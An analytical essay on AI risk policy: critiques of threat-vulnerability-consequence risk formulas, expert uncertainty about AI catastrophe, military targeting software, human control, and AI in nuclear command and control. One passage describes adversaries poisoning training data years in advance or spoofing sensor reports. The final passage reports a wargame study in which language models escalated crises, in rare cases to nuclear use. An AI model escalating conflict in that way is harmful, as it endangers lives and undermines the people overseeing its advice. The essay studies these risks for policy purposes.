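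The evidence that vaccination works against polio is far stronger than the evidence that hotlines prevent nuclear war. Health officials can compare the number of cases before and after a vaccination campaign, but wars that a hotline prevented can't be observed. FAS acknowledges in a note that scholars disagree about how well measures such as hotlines worked.

Polio also shows that the factors aren't independent, because lowering vulnerability lowered the threat too. This dependence helped the defenders, but it can hurt them when the attackers are human.

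### Attackers who choose

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula ignores correlations among its factors and is a poor guide to where to spend money on defense. In a simple invented example, one site has a 90% chance of falling to an attack and another has a 10% chance. Someone attacks one of them once a year, and a successful attack causes the same loss, C, at either site. An analyst who doesn't know which site will be attacked might assign each a threat of 50%, which gives an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.9C + 0.5 × 0.1C, or 0.5C a year. But an attacker who can tell which site is weaker will choose it every time, so the expected loss is 0.9C a year.

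The same mistake leads to wasted money. If the government makes the strong site impregnable, the analyst's risk estimate falls from 0.5C to 0.45C, but the true risk stays at 0.9C because the attacker was never going to attack that site.

DHS acknowledged this problem in an entry on "threat shifting", warning that barriers around one of several neighboring government buildings may lead attackers to pick another. It adds that the barriers can still be worth having, since changing plans may use up attackers' time and resources or expose them to surveillance. But attackers may also shift to a target where an attack would do more damage.

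A committee of outside experts examined DHS's use of the formula in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break down risk, and agreed that analysts could in principle estimate each factor in light of the others and then multiply. In the two-site case, they would get the right answer by assigning the weak site a threat of 100% and the strong one 0%. But the committee was concerned that each new defense changes what attackers do, so the estimates go out of date as soon as anyone acts on them. It concluded that the product is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism.

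The committee thought the formula was much better suited to natural hazards. In a flood, the river's flow is the threat, the chance that a levee fails is the vulnerability, and the damage is the consequence. Forecasters may have used this approach on the Thames as early as the nineteenth century. It works because the river's flow doesn't depend on which levee is weakest. Floods still involve some feedback, because better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which raises the damage when a flood does get through.

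Attackers can also learn things that the defender doesn't know, and this can change which defense is best. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the toll to 200,000. Heavy protection against B seems best, since B looks better to the attacker. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't, heavy protection against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while light protection against both saves 576,000.

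AI could make such research easier, for instance by helping hackers rehearse an attack on a copy of the target's software. In another version of the example, the attacker can check both plans and acts only if one will work. The chance of an attempt falls from 100% to 72%, so an analyst who counted only attempts would think the situation was improving. Brown and Cox treat this as the least risky case for the defender. That seems wrong on their own figures, because every attempt now succeeds, and the chance of a successful attack before any defenses has risen from 60% to 72%.

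### A heuristic without numbers

FAS concedes most of this. *Converging Risks* cites both Cox and the National Research Council, warns that attackers adapt, and describes TVC as "a heuristic, and not a literal equation". FAS adds that the factors are even harder to separate in complex, tightly connected systems, where an AI system might itself become a threat.

Whether this answers the critics depends on how the heuristic is used. Ezell had earlier defended the formula with the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that nobody had shown TVC to give better results than chance, and that analysts should stop using it. They objected to feeding expert guesses into the formula to decide where money should go. FAS doesn't do that. It assigns no numbers to the factors when it sets out the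 framework, and its booklet for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, applies all three to a cyberattack without any figures.

The formula is still useful as a checklist for finding places to intervene. In the case of AI-assisted hackers, restricting their access to AI reduces the threat, repairing software reduces vulnerability, and keeping backups reduces the consequences. Someone who thinks first of restricting access might overlook repairs and backups, which would help even if the restrictions failed.

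Some other checklists handle accidents more easily. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws flowcharts of the steps from a hazard to the final harm, so that people can look for steps to block. Chin avoids the usual term "threat modeling" because some AI risks involve no clear attacker.

Without numbers, officials can't use TVC to rank risks. FAS advises them to work out which factor is most tractable in a given case, but they can't use the formula to tell whether a dollar does more good in biosecurity or in nuclear early warning. They can't safely add risks up either. In the two-site case, the expected loss is 0.9C if the attacker picks the weak site and 0.1C if the attacker picks the strong one. Adding these gives C, which is too high because there is only one attack. A total for AI risk could similarly count one terrorist group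 under both biology and cyber, even though the group had the resources for only one attack. The total could also be too low if one disaster set off another.

Putting numbers into the formula wouldn't necessarily help. Officials showed the National Research Council committee a calculation, using made-up data for downtown Chicago, in which better protection produced "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee noted that if the underlying scores were off by 20%, the comparison could reverse. FEMA, the disaster agency within DHS, had set vulnerability to 1 for every grant applicant, partly because it lacked the staff to assess them all. Since it also gave threat little weight, its risk formula mostly measured population.

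Break-even analysis is a more modest use of numbers. DHS describes it as finding the lowest threat at which a policy is worth its cost. In the invented example with 1,000 deaths, a safeguard that cut the chance of success from 30% to 15% would save 150 lives for each attempted attack. At $5 million per life saved, a value DHS uses for illustration, that comes to $750 million. A safeguard costing $15 million a year would pay for itself if the yearly chance of an attempt were at least 2%, so officials would only have to judge whether the chance was above or below 2%. The result still depends on estimates of vulnerability and consequence, and it is too favorable if attackers move to another target.

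### Separating ignorance from chance

Even that judgment may be too hard for a kind of attack nobody has seen. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a different way to express what experts think in such cases. The brief comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. "P(doom)" is popular shorthand for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse.

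Lohn distinguishes randomness from ignorance with the example of a six-sided die. If you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3. The evidence supports a star only to the degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief, because you know of one star among six sides. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance. If you saw the remaining sides, all three numbers would be the same.

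An expert on AI risk could likewise divide 100% among the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. Plausibility is 100% minus the evidence against. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it.

This can show what a disagreement is about. In one study, a group of skeptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have exactly the same Belief:

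| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

If these were their real views, the groups would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and disagree only about the case against it. Nobody asked them, however, and Lohn thinks they probably differed on both. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the skeptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

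The method has problems when analysts combine the judgments of several experts. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If both assign their remaining confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they treat the remainder as evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst applies. Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts who can't estimate a probability may be no better at estimating Belief.

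Analysts must also decide which outcomes to ask the experts about. The die has six known sides, but *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully list the possible outcomes of frontier AI, so analysts should construct disaster scenarios before assigning losses and probabilities to them. Lohn can avoid this problem by asking only whether a catastrophe will happen, since the answer must be yes or no, but so broad an answer gives officials little idea of what to do.

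Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a risk. They could use TVC to ask this about each factor separately: whether AI makes more people capable of an attack, whether it makes the attack more likely to succeed, and whether it would make the damage worse. The answers would show where more research is most needed, though policymakers still wouldn't know how an attacker will respond to a new defense. Ordinary probabilities will often be good enough for cyber intrusions, which Lohn notes are common enough to produce statistics. For an engineered pandemic, a single probability may hide how little is known.

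## AI in military decisions and the meaning of human control

*Converging Risks* uses mostly military examples in its chapters on threat, vulnerability and consequence, because military decisions combine high stakes and little time with an enemy who is trying to make the system fail. One of the project's workshops also covered military AI, and FAS published a memo on it, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Integration*, in December 2025. In the briefing booklet, Reddie, Stephenson and Lim cite the memo to support their point that AI spreads quickly among states, companies and other groups, which lowers barriers to entry and makes access harder to control.

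FAS thinks the growing danger of military AI may lie less in autonomy than in a gradual loss of control, understanding and restraint as rivals hurry to adopt it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly calls the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of operation the most urgent issue, and Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) argues that the deeper danger is worse human judgment. Public debate, however, is mostly about fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval.

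The two dangers are more alike than this contrast suggests. If an officer approves every target that software proposes, the result is much the same as if the officer weren't there.

### How AI enters a targeting chain

Much of the AI in question supports decisions without formally making them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes systems that process large volumes of data and generate recommendations for military decision-makers. On a 2025 panel for the trade publication Breaking Defense, the journalist Sydney Freedberg compared the ones that rank targets to "Amazon recommendations, except for bombing things". Harvard's Belfer Center names two, Lavender and Gospel, that armed forces have used in active conflicts. The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, through which US forces have reportedly used Anthropic's model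 Claude in the war with Iran.

A simplified targeting chain has five steps:

1. Satellites, drones, intercepted messages and other sources supply data.
2. Software combines the data and labels what it finds, such as a truck or a missile launcher.
3. Software ranks the possible targets and may suggest a weapon and a time.
4. An officer approves or rejects each target.
5. A unit attacks, and its report on the result becomes new data.

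Planning works in a similar way, except that the recommendation might be to move ships or raise the readiness of air defenses.

Much depends on the officer, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose software scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the other 9,900 vehicles. Its maker could truthfully say it classifies about 98% of vehicles correctly, but only 90 of the 288 flagged vehicles, or 31%, are launchers. If the officer approves the whole list, most of the strikes will hit the wrong vehicle.

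If the officer spends ten seconds checking each vehicle on the list, the job takes 48 minutes. At three minutes each, which might allow a look at a second image, it takes more than 14 hours. Much of the speed that makes the software attractive therefore depends on how little checking the officer does.

### Delegation and lost visibility

FAS traces the weakening of human control to three processes: delegation, loss of visibility and loss of institutional restraint. On delegation, it draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that when the parts of a complex system depend tightly on one another, failures can spread before anyone can stop them. When software passes its results straight to the next step, a person may have to act before examining them.

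Delegation also means that the software in the example makes most of the decisions before the officer starts. The officer can reject any vehicle on the list but never sees the 9,712 vehicles the software left out, ten of which are launchers. Responsibility becomes harder to assign too, because the officer relied on the software, and its maker may have relied on someone else's data.

Visibility suffers because many models produce results without a clear explanation. The officer may see a score of 90% beside a vehicle without knowing what the score is based on. Such a score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten vehicles with that score are launchers. Engineers can check this in peacetime, but the scores may become unreliable when the enemy changes its equipment or starts hiding it differently.

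An enemy can also corrupt the data. Military systems use commercial satellite images, open-source material, and data from contractors and allies, and FAS warns that it can be extremely difficult to trace an error to its source. An attacker might tamper with training data years before a war, leaving a flaw that appears only in a crisis. During the war, the attacker could fake a launcher's radar signature or flood the system with misleading reports so that it ranks real launchers lower.

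Combining several sources protects against this only if the sources are independent. If three reports of a launcher all come from one doctored image, the software counts the same false information three times, and the launcher looks strongly confirmed. Even the suspicion of tampering can do harm, because commanders may ignore a system that nobody has tampered with.

When an enemy jams GPS or communications, a drone has to rely more on its own software, and operators may defer more to automated functions even though nobody has tested them well in those conditions. FAS says contests between autonomous systems and the methods used to defeat them are already visible in Ukraine.

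### Little evidence from war

Commanders have few past cases to tell them when to trust AI systems, so they rely on substitutes, and FAS finds weaknesses in all of them. Simulations may leave out an enemy who adapts. Red teams, who play the attacker, find only the flaws they can imagine and have some incentive to look for. Extrapolating from other uses of AI assumes that those uses resemble war. FAS discloses that one of the report's authors designs wargames and could benefit if people used synthetic data to validate military models, so the criticism runs against that author's interest.

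Software that passes a fairly large test can still make many errors. If it wrongly flags none of 300 harmless vehicles, testers can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 1%. A 1% rate would still mean 99 mistakes among the 9,900 harmless vehicles in the example. The calculation also assumes that conditions in the war will resemble those in the test.

The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, should supply some of the missing evidence. More than three months into the war, the journalist Missy Ryan introduced a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, and said the US military was using powerful AI tools and some new autonomous weapons in new ways. But experience against one enemy may be a poor guide to fighting another. Armies also learn more about some errors than others, because a strike on an empty truck is less likely to be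 investigated than one on a crowded market.

FAS calls the thin evidence "a structural feature" of military AI, more than a gap that time will fill. But Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who took part in the project, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience of it. Horowitz's view seems right for routine targeting, where an army at war makes thousands of decisions and can check some of them afterwards. It is less likely to hold for decisions on the brink of nuclear war, which are too rare to provide much experience.

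### Restraint and the rush to adopt

Institutions can compensate for limited evidence by moving slowly, but the US military has orders to move fast. In a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to eliminate "bureaucratic barriers to deeper integration". Some of those barriers are no doubt useless, but they could also include tests that delay faulty systems.

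The way officials measure success adds to the pressure. FAS reports that they often judge it by how many AI systems the military has fielded, or how quickly. Judged by number, an office that fields 20 systems has done twice as well as one that fields ten, even if the second tested 20 and found that half didn't work. FAS also finds that the armed services test systems by different standards, so one service may learn very little from another's good result.

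*Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025) argues that the Pentagon needs AI for deterrence but lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon run its own tests instead of relying on vendors, keep testing systems after it buys them, and measure how well people and AI perform together. Measuring joint performance is the most relevant to human control, because a model's score alone doesn't show whether an officer will catch its mistakes.

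There is a reasonable case for adopting military AI quickly. If AI helps an army find launchers before they fire, delaying its adoption will lead to deaths. Some of the evidence that critics want can also come only from use. Adoption is also slower than official statements suggest. A Carnegie Endowment paper by a former Army aviation officer finds that AI is increasingly used in decision support and intelligence analysis, but wider use faces many barriers, especially in physical systems such as autonomous drones.

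Critics reply that the race with China has become an excuse. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that officials and companies use it to justify abandoning long-established safety frameworks, harming both safety and security. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warns that rushed adoption could leave the military with systems that don't work and that kill too many civilians. The critics have the stronger argument on testing, because the race justifies fielding working systems quickly but doesn't justify skipping the tests that show whether they work.

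### What makes human control meaningful

Governments often answer these worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each use of force. A person can formally meet that requirement just by pressing a button, but meaningful human control requires someone with the time, information and authority to judge and refuse. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim likewise write in their booklet that a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person "can actually exercise judgment".

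The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* reports that critics find the wording vague, and notes that a senior official can grant a waiver. "Appropriate" judgment could mean carefully reviewing every target, or giving a general order that lets a weapon pick its own targets for an hour.

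An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike on one of the 288 flagged vehicles is in the loop but has almost no meaningful control. Ten seconds is enough to read the label and glance at a picture, but not to ask for another image or find out whether civilians are nearby. If the picture is the one the software used, it offers little independent information. The officer may formally have the authority to refuse, but could hesitate to use it if a refusal needs a written explanation and an approval doesn't.

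People can also exercise judgment earlier, so control doesn't always require more seconds at the end. A ship's captain might switch on automatic defenses for 20 minutes against fast missiles approaching over open sea. Nobody would have time to examine each missile, but the captain has chosen the place, the period and the kind of target. The captain therefore has a better claim to control than the officer does, provided that little else in the area resembles a missile.

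During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot was built for a narrow task, but its crews still had to decide whether to trust a classification that turned out to be wrong.

Armies could test whether officers have meaningful control by adding known false targets to the lists they review during exercises and counting how many they reject. If officers approve nearly all of the false targets, their review is a formality, even if it satisfies the rules. Airport security uses a similar test, in which fake images of weapons occasionally appear on X-ray screens so that supervisors can check whether staff are paying attention.

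### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Such a test would measure automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. Time pressure and too much information worsen this bias by making independent checking harder. Garcia (2025) warns in *AI in military decision-making* that AI is shortening the time for human judgment and that commanders may come to rely on its advice.

FAS relies repeatedly on an experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice described as coming from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and leveled off among those who knew the most.

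This pattern is a concern for an army that plans to give everyone a short course on AI, since a little knowledge may be worse than none. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives were at stake. Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's existing knowledge and didn't assign anyone to training, so the experiment can't show that more training would correct the bias. Newer tools may add another problem, because language models can produce fluent justifications for wrong answers. In March 2026, Defense One cited research suggesting that such tools can undermine human thought and communication.

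Long use of AI can also erode skills. An analyst who has spent years approving the software's labels may no longer be able to find a launcher unaided, and so can't tell when the software has missed one. FAS describes a loop in which reliance on AI weakens people's skills, which makes them rely on it more. The loss of skill would be most serious if the software stopped working during a war. This is a realistic prospect because much military AI depends on commercial data centers, and Iran targeted some of Amazon's in 2026.

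People can also make the opposite error and ignore a machine that is right. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. They were under great stress and expected an attack. Better use of the system's information might have saved the airliner.

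The best argument for AI in targeting is that software doesn't get tired, frightened or angry as people do, and that a person and a machine can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose that an analyst working alone misidentifies 5% of harmless vehicles as launchers, and that these mistakes are independent of the software's. The analyst would then wrongly approve only about ten of the 198 harmless vehicles on the list, reducing wrongful strikes by 95%, though the analyst would also reject some real launchers.

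That result holds only if the analyst's mistakes are independent of the software's. If seeing the software's label makes the analyst likely to agree with it, the figure climbs back toward 198. Supporters of military AI and people who worry about automation bias therefore disagree largely about how independent human judgment remains in practice. Asking analysts to record their own view before they see the software's would help, but it would use up some of the time the software saved.

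### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a legal dispute arose over who should set limits on military AI. US forces used Claude in the operation that captured the former Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Perry World House (2026), the research center that Horowitz directs. The details are unconfirmed, and Anthropic refused to discuss them. Its usage terms prohibit violent or destructive uses.

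According to the blog essay *Hallucinating the Firing Solution* (2026), Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions in an open contract dispute with the government. The restrictions banned mass surveillance of American citizens and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight of targeting and firing. Hegseth insisted on access for "any lawful purpose". The government then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had applied such a designation to an American company under the relevant law. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two federal courts, alleging that the government had broken administrative law and punished the company for its views.

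Hegseth had a point about accountability, because voters can remove a government but not a software company. An army also can't rely on a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak safeguard when the Pentagon's own directive requires only "appropriate" judgment, and Anthropic knows its model's weaknesses better than most of its customers do. FAS uses the dispute to illustrate the gaps in understanding and responsibility that arise when one organization builds a system and another uses it.

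Anthropic's restriction on weapons was narrower than the publicity suggested. It allowed the military to use Claude to help choose targets as long as people oversaw the targeting and firing. Whether ten seconds of approval would count as oversight is still unsettled, and Anthropic could hardly check what oversight took place because it sees little of classified operations. Its lawsuits concerned how the government treated a supplier, so a ruling on them wouldn't settle how much human control is needed.

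The executive branch has more direct influence over that question. Rocco reports in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that a 2026 White House memorandum orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and to speed up its adoption of advanced models from several vendors. The update could replace "appropriate levels" with something more exact. Having more vendors would make the military less dependent on any one of them, so a single company's refusal would be a less effective limit.

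### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Rules that bind one government or company do little to restrain its rivals, which is why people seek international rules. The Global Challenges Foundation notes that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons has met since 2017 without producing a binding agreement. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

Support for a related effort, the summits on responsible military AI, has shrunk. About 60 countries endorsed the results of each of the first two, in 2023 and 2024. Only 35 endorsed those of the third, in Spain in 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

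Anyone drafting international rules will have to decide how much human involvement exempts a weapon from them. If formal approval is enough, a government could comply by giving an officer ten seconds to approve the result of an otherwise automatic process. A stricter standard would extend the rules to much of the decision-support software that armies already use, and those armies would probably resist it.

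Compliance with any definition of human control will also be hard to verify. FAS points out that outsiders can rarely confirm a government's claim to keep a human in the loop, and that governments have reasons to exaggerate or hide how much they have automated. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could remove the need for human approval without changing anything they can see. Records of how long officers took to decide and how often they refused approval would be better evidence, though few armies would show them to a rival.

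## AI in nuclear command, control and communications

Few people want software to decide whether to start a nuclear war, but it is harder to say how much AI can contribute to that decision before a leader's approval becomes a formality. FAS began its project with this subject in February 2025 and returned to it in the last workshop a year later.

### From sensor to presidential order

The American NC3 system must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use, and that nobody can ever use them without that order. More than 200 programs of sensors, computers, radios, aircraft and command posts serve this "always/never" rule. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) describes how they would respond to a Russian attack. FAS published that paper outside the project, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation.

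1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the launches, and large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain track the missiles. The military wants confirmation from independent kinds of sensor, since a fault in one is unlikely to show up in another.
2. Officers assess the warning in a series of conferences, which become more urgent as the evidence gets firmer.
3. The president hears the options and chooses. A military aide carries the war plans in a briefcase, the "football", and the president confirms his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit".
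4. The Pentagon's command center turns the decision into a short encrypted order and sends it by several routes at once. Aircraft trailing long antennas relay it to submerged submarines.
5. Crews check that the order is authentic, and at least two people must act together. Most weapons also have electronic locks that need a code.

An attack from another continent might leave 15 to 30 minutes for all this, and one from a nearby submarine only a few. Even so, Hays notes that engineers designed the electronic locks to add a delay so that people could make a final check. Someone tuning software for speed could easily mistake that delay for a fault.

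Computers have supported nuclear command, control and communications since the 1950s, when an air-defense network called SAGE used them to process radar data and guide interceptors. Early-warning radars filtered out clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellites could recognize a missile's exhaust. The Soviet Union went further with a semi-automated system called Perimetr. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership.

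Older automation of this kind mostly follows rules that people wrote, so engineers can inspect each rule. Machine-learning systems learn their behavior from data and can act in ways their designers didn't expect. Participants in the first workshop said the United States uses rule-based AI to combine warning data from several command centers. They thought it was probably exploring machine learning, but couldn't tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

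### Where specialists see the danger

In its memo on that workshop, the Federation of American Scientists reports that the 30 participants considered maintenance and logistics low-risk uses of AI, and planning, targeting and decision support high-risk ones. They thought AI was safest where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people have time to check the output. Nuclear crises meet none of these conditions. Real crises are so rare that developers might train a model on invented ones, perhaps written by another model.

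Austin Long's background paper for the Federation of American Scientists memo of March 2026 ranks the same uses rather differently, as does Hays.

| Use of AI | Workshop, 2025 | Long | Hays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Early warning | Low for rule-based AI, higher for generative | Modest | High if opaque models drive the assessment |
| Routing of messages | Higher with generative AI | Fairly low | Medium |
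| Planning and targeting | High | Fairly low | Medium |
| Advice to the president | High | Rises as AI takes a more active part | High if leaders defer to it under time pressure |
| Launch without human approval | Should be off limits | Extreme | High |

Long and the workshop participants disagree less about planning than they appear to. Long means work such as sorting satellite images, which analysts already do with machine learning and can check in peacetime. Workshop participants worried about plans that are based on theory or biased information. Long also warns that AI could produce new options in a crisis faster than the rest of the system can handle them.

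Long starts the discussion of presidential advice with the binder of reference material that presidents have today. Someone could put the same pages on a tablet, add links to databases, have the software predict what the president is looking for, and finally have it recommend a course of action. Each change seems reasonable on its own, which makes it hard to say where to stop.

Participants knew of no official US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3, or for comparing it with a change that involves no AI. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated the principle that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. An engineer can't tell from this whether a warning tool that errs once in 10,000 cases is good enough. There was still time to write better rules, because much of the equipment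 was too old to run modern AI.

FAS made five recommendations after the workshop:

1. Write explicit guidelines and metrics for judging proposed uses of AI.
2. Turn human control into technical requirements, training and doctrine, and keep AI away from launch authority.
3. Check whether a simpler change would bring similar benefits at lower risk.
4. Open talks with other nuclear powers, starting with shared terminology and confidence-building measures.
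5. Maintain the skills of the people who run nuclear operations, and train them to question AI under stress.

The third is the most useful, because people excited about a new tool tend to skip that comparison. A separate FAS policy memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, addresses the first by naming the agencies that should write the guidelines. It also proposes testing AI tools with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

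### Does AI give leaders more time?

The main argument for AI in decision support is that it would give the president more time. It has five premises:

1. After a warning, the president has only minutes to decide.
2. Staff spend some of those minutes collecting, checking and presenting information.
3. AI can do this work faster without making it less accurate.
4. The president gets the minutes saved.
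5. With more time, the president is less likely to order a launch by mistake.

The first premise holds only if the president might launch before the enemy's missiles land. A president who was willing to absorb the attack and retaliate with the surviving forces, chiefly submarines, would have no such deadline. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would wait. The serious drawback of waiting is that the attack could destroy the land-based missiles in their silos. But the option illustrates FAS's objection that leaders can gain time without AI, by changing doctrine or organization or by using simpler equipment. Supporters of AI would have to show that it works better than those alternatives, and FAS found that nobody had tested this.

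Hays gives the third premise some support, arguing that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave time for longer conferences with more people. The time AI could add is limited, however, because a ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

The fourth premise, that the president gets the time AI saves, is the weakest. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, staff need 8 minutes to analyze the warning, and sending the order takes 5, the president has 12 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to 3 minutes, the president has 17, but only if nobody else uses the extra time. Workshop participants warned that faster analysis may encourage faster decisions and speed up the whole crisis. Advisers might present their recommendation five minutes earlier and expect an answer that much sooner. A rival who expected this might hurry too.

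A panelist at the 2026 workshop made the related point that delay can calm a crisis because diplomacy works through slow human channels. The Pentagon could protect the time AI saves with a rule, for example that nobody may recommend a launch until a second kind of sensor has reported. Without such a rule, the argument shows only that AI could give leaders more time.

### Two false warnings

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported several American missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false and didn't report an attack to his superiors. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile exhaust.

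An AI system trained on thousands of images of sunlit clouds might have rejected the false alarm before Petrov saw it. But if the training data had contained nothing similar, the same system could have classified the signal as an attack with high confidence. Petrov doubted the report partly because the satellite system was new and a real first strike was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. He would have found it harder to doubt a system that had been right for ten years.

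In 1983, Petrov needed to wait until ground radars could show whether any missiles were coming. Faster satellite analysis would only have produced the false alarm sooner.

A system with fewer false alarms can be more dangerous if people stop questioning it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years and officers fail to catch one in 1,000. The yearly chance of disaster is then one in 10,000. If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, but officers come to trust it so much that they miss one in 50, the yearly chance doubles to one in 5,000. Nobody knows the real figures, which is another reason to test people and software together.

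In November 1979, data from a training tape caused a false alarm by making American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. Officers held a threat assessment conference but went no further, because the warning sensors showed no missiles. Software that merged every source into one score could hide such a contradiction, so officers would still need to see each sensor's reading separately.

This will matter more as the military adds large numbers of cheaper satellites. Today's main warning satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, but some of the newer networks have not. Hays asks how officers should weigh the poorer data from uncertified networks, and the Pentagon will need an answer before it lets AI combine that data with data from certified satellites.

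### AI outside the nuclear system

AI can influence nuclear decisions even if it is kept out of NC3. Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyze drone footage with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argues that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems can give leaders false confidence in what they know. For example, a language model might summarize reports about a rival's troop movements, and an analyst might use the summary in a briefing without mentioning the model. The president's advisers would then have no reason to check for mistakes typical of language models.

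Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This is sensible and easy to do, although analysts may not know which tools shaped the reports they rely on. The Institute for Security and Technology included a similar concern in one of the scenarios for its April 2025 workshop. In that scenario, governments keep AI out of nuclear decisions, but it gradually enters through intelligence filtering and cyber defense.

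Shanahan also writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3. This seems to conflict with the first workshop's finding that early warning already uses simple AI. It also seems to conflict with a statement he quotes from General Anthony Cotton, who told the Senate in 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making. Some people say NC3 has used AI for decades and others say it uses none, often because they define "AI" differently.

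AI could also weaken strategic stability by making nuclear weapons easier to find. Deterrence depends on each side having enough weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI could reliably locate mobile launchers and submarines, a government might fear losing its arsenal and decide to fire early. A promise to keep humans in control of launches does not address this risk. In a paper for the first workshop, Jon Wolfsthal writes that American planners might be tempted to attempt a "splendid strike", which would destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces and rely on missile defenses to limit the response. He finds it hard to imagine a president asking the Navy to stop getting better at finding Russian or Chinese submarines.

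### Language models in wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave in a crisis. In each simulation, copies of the same model led eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

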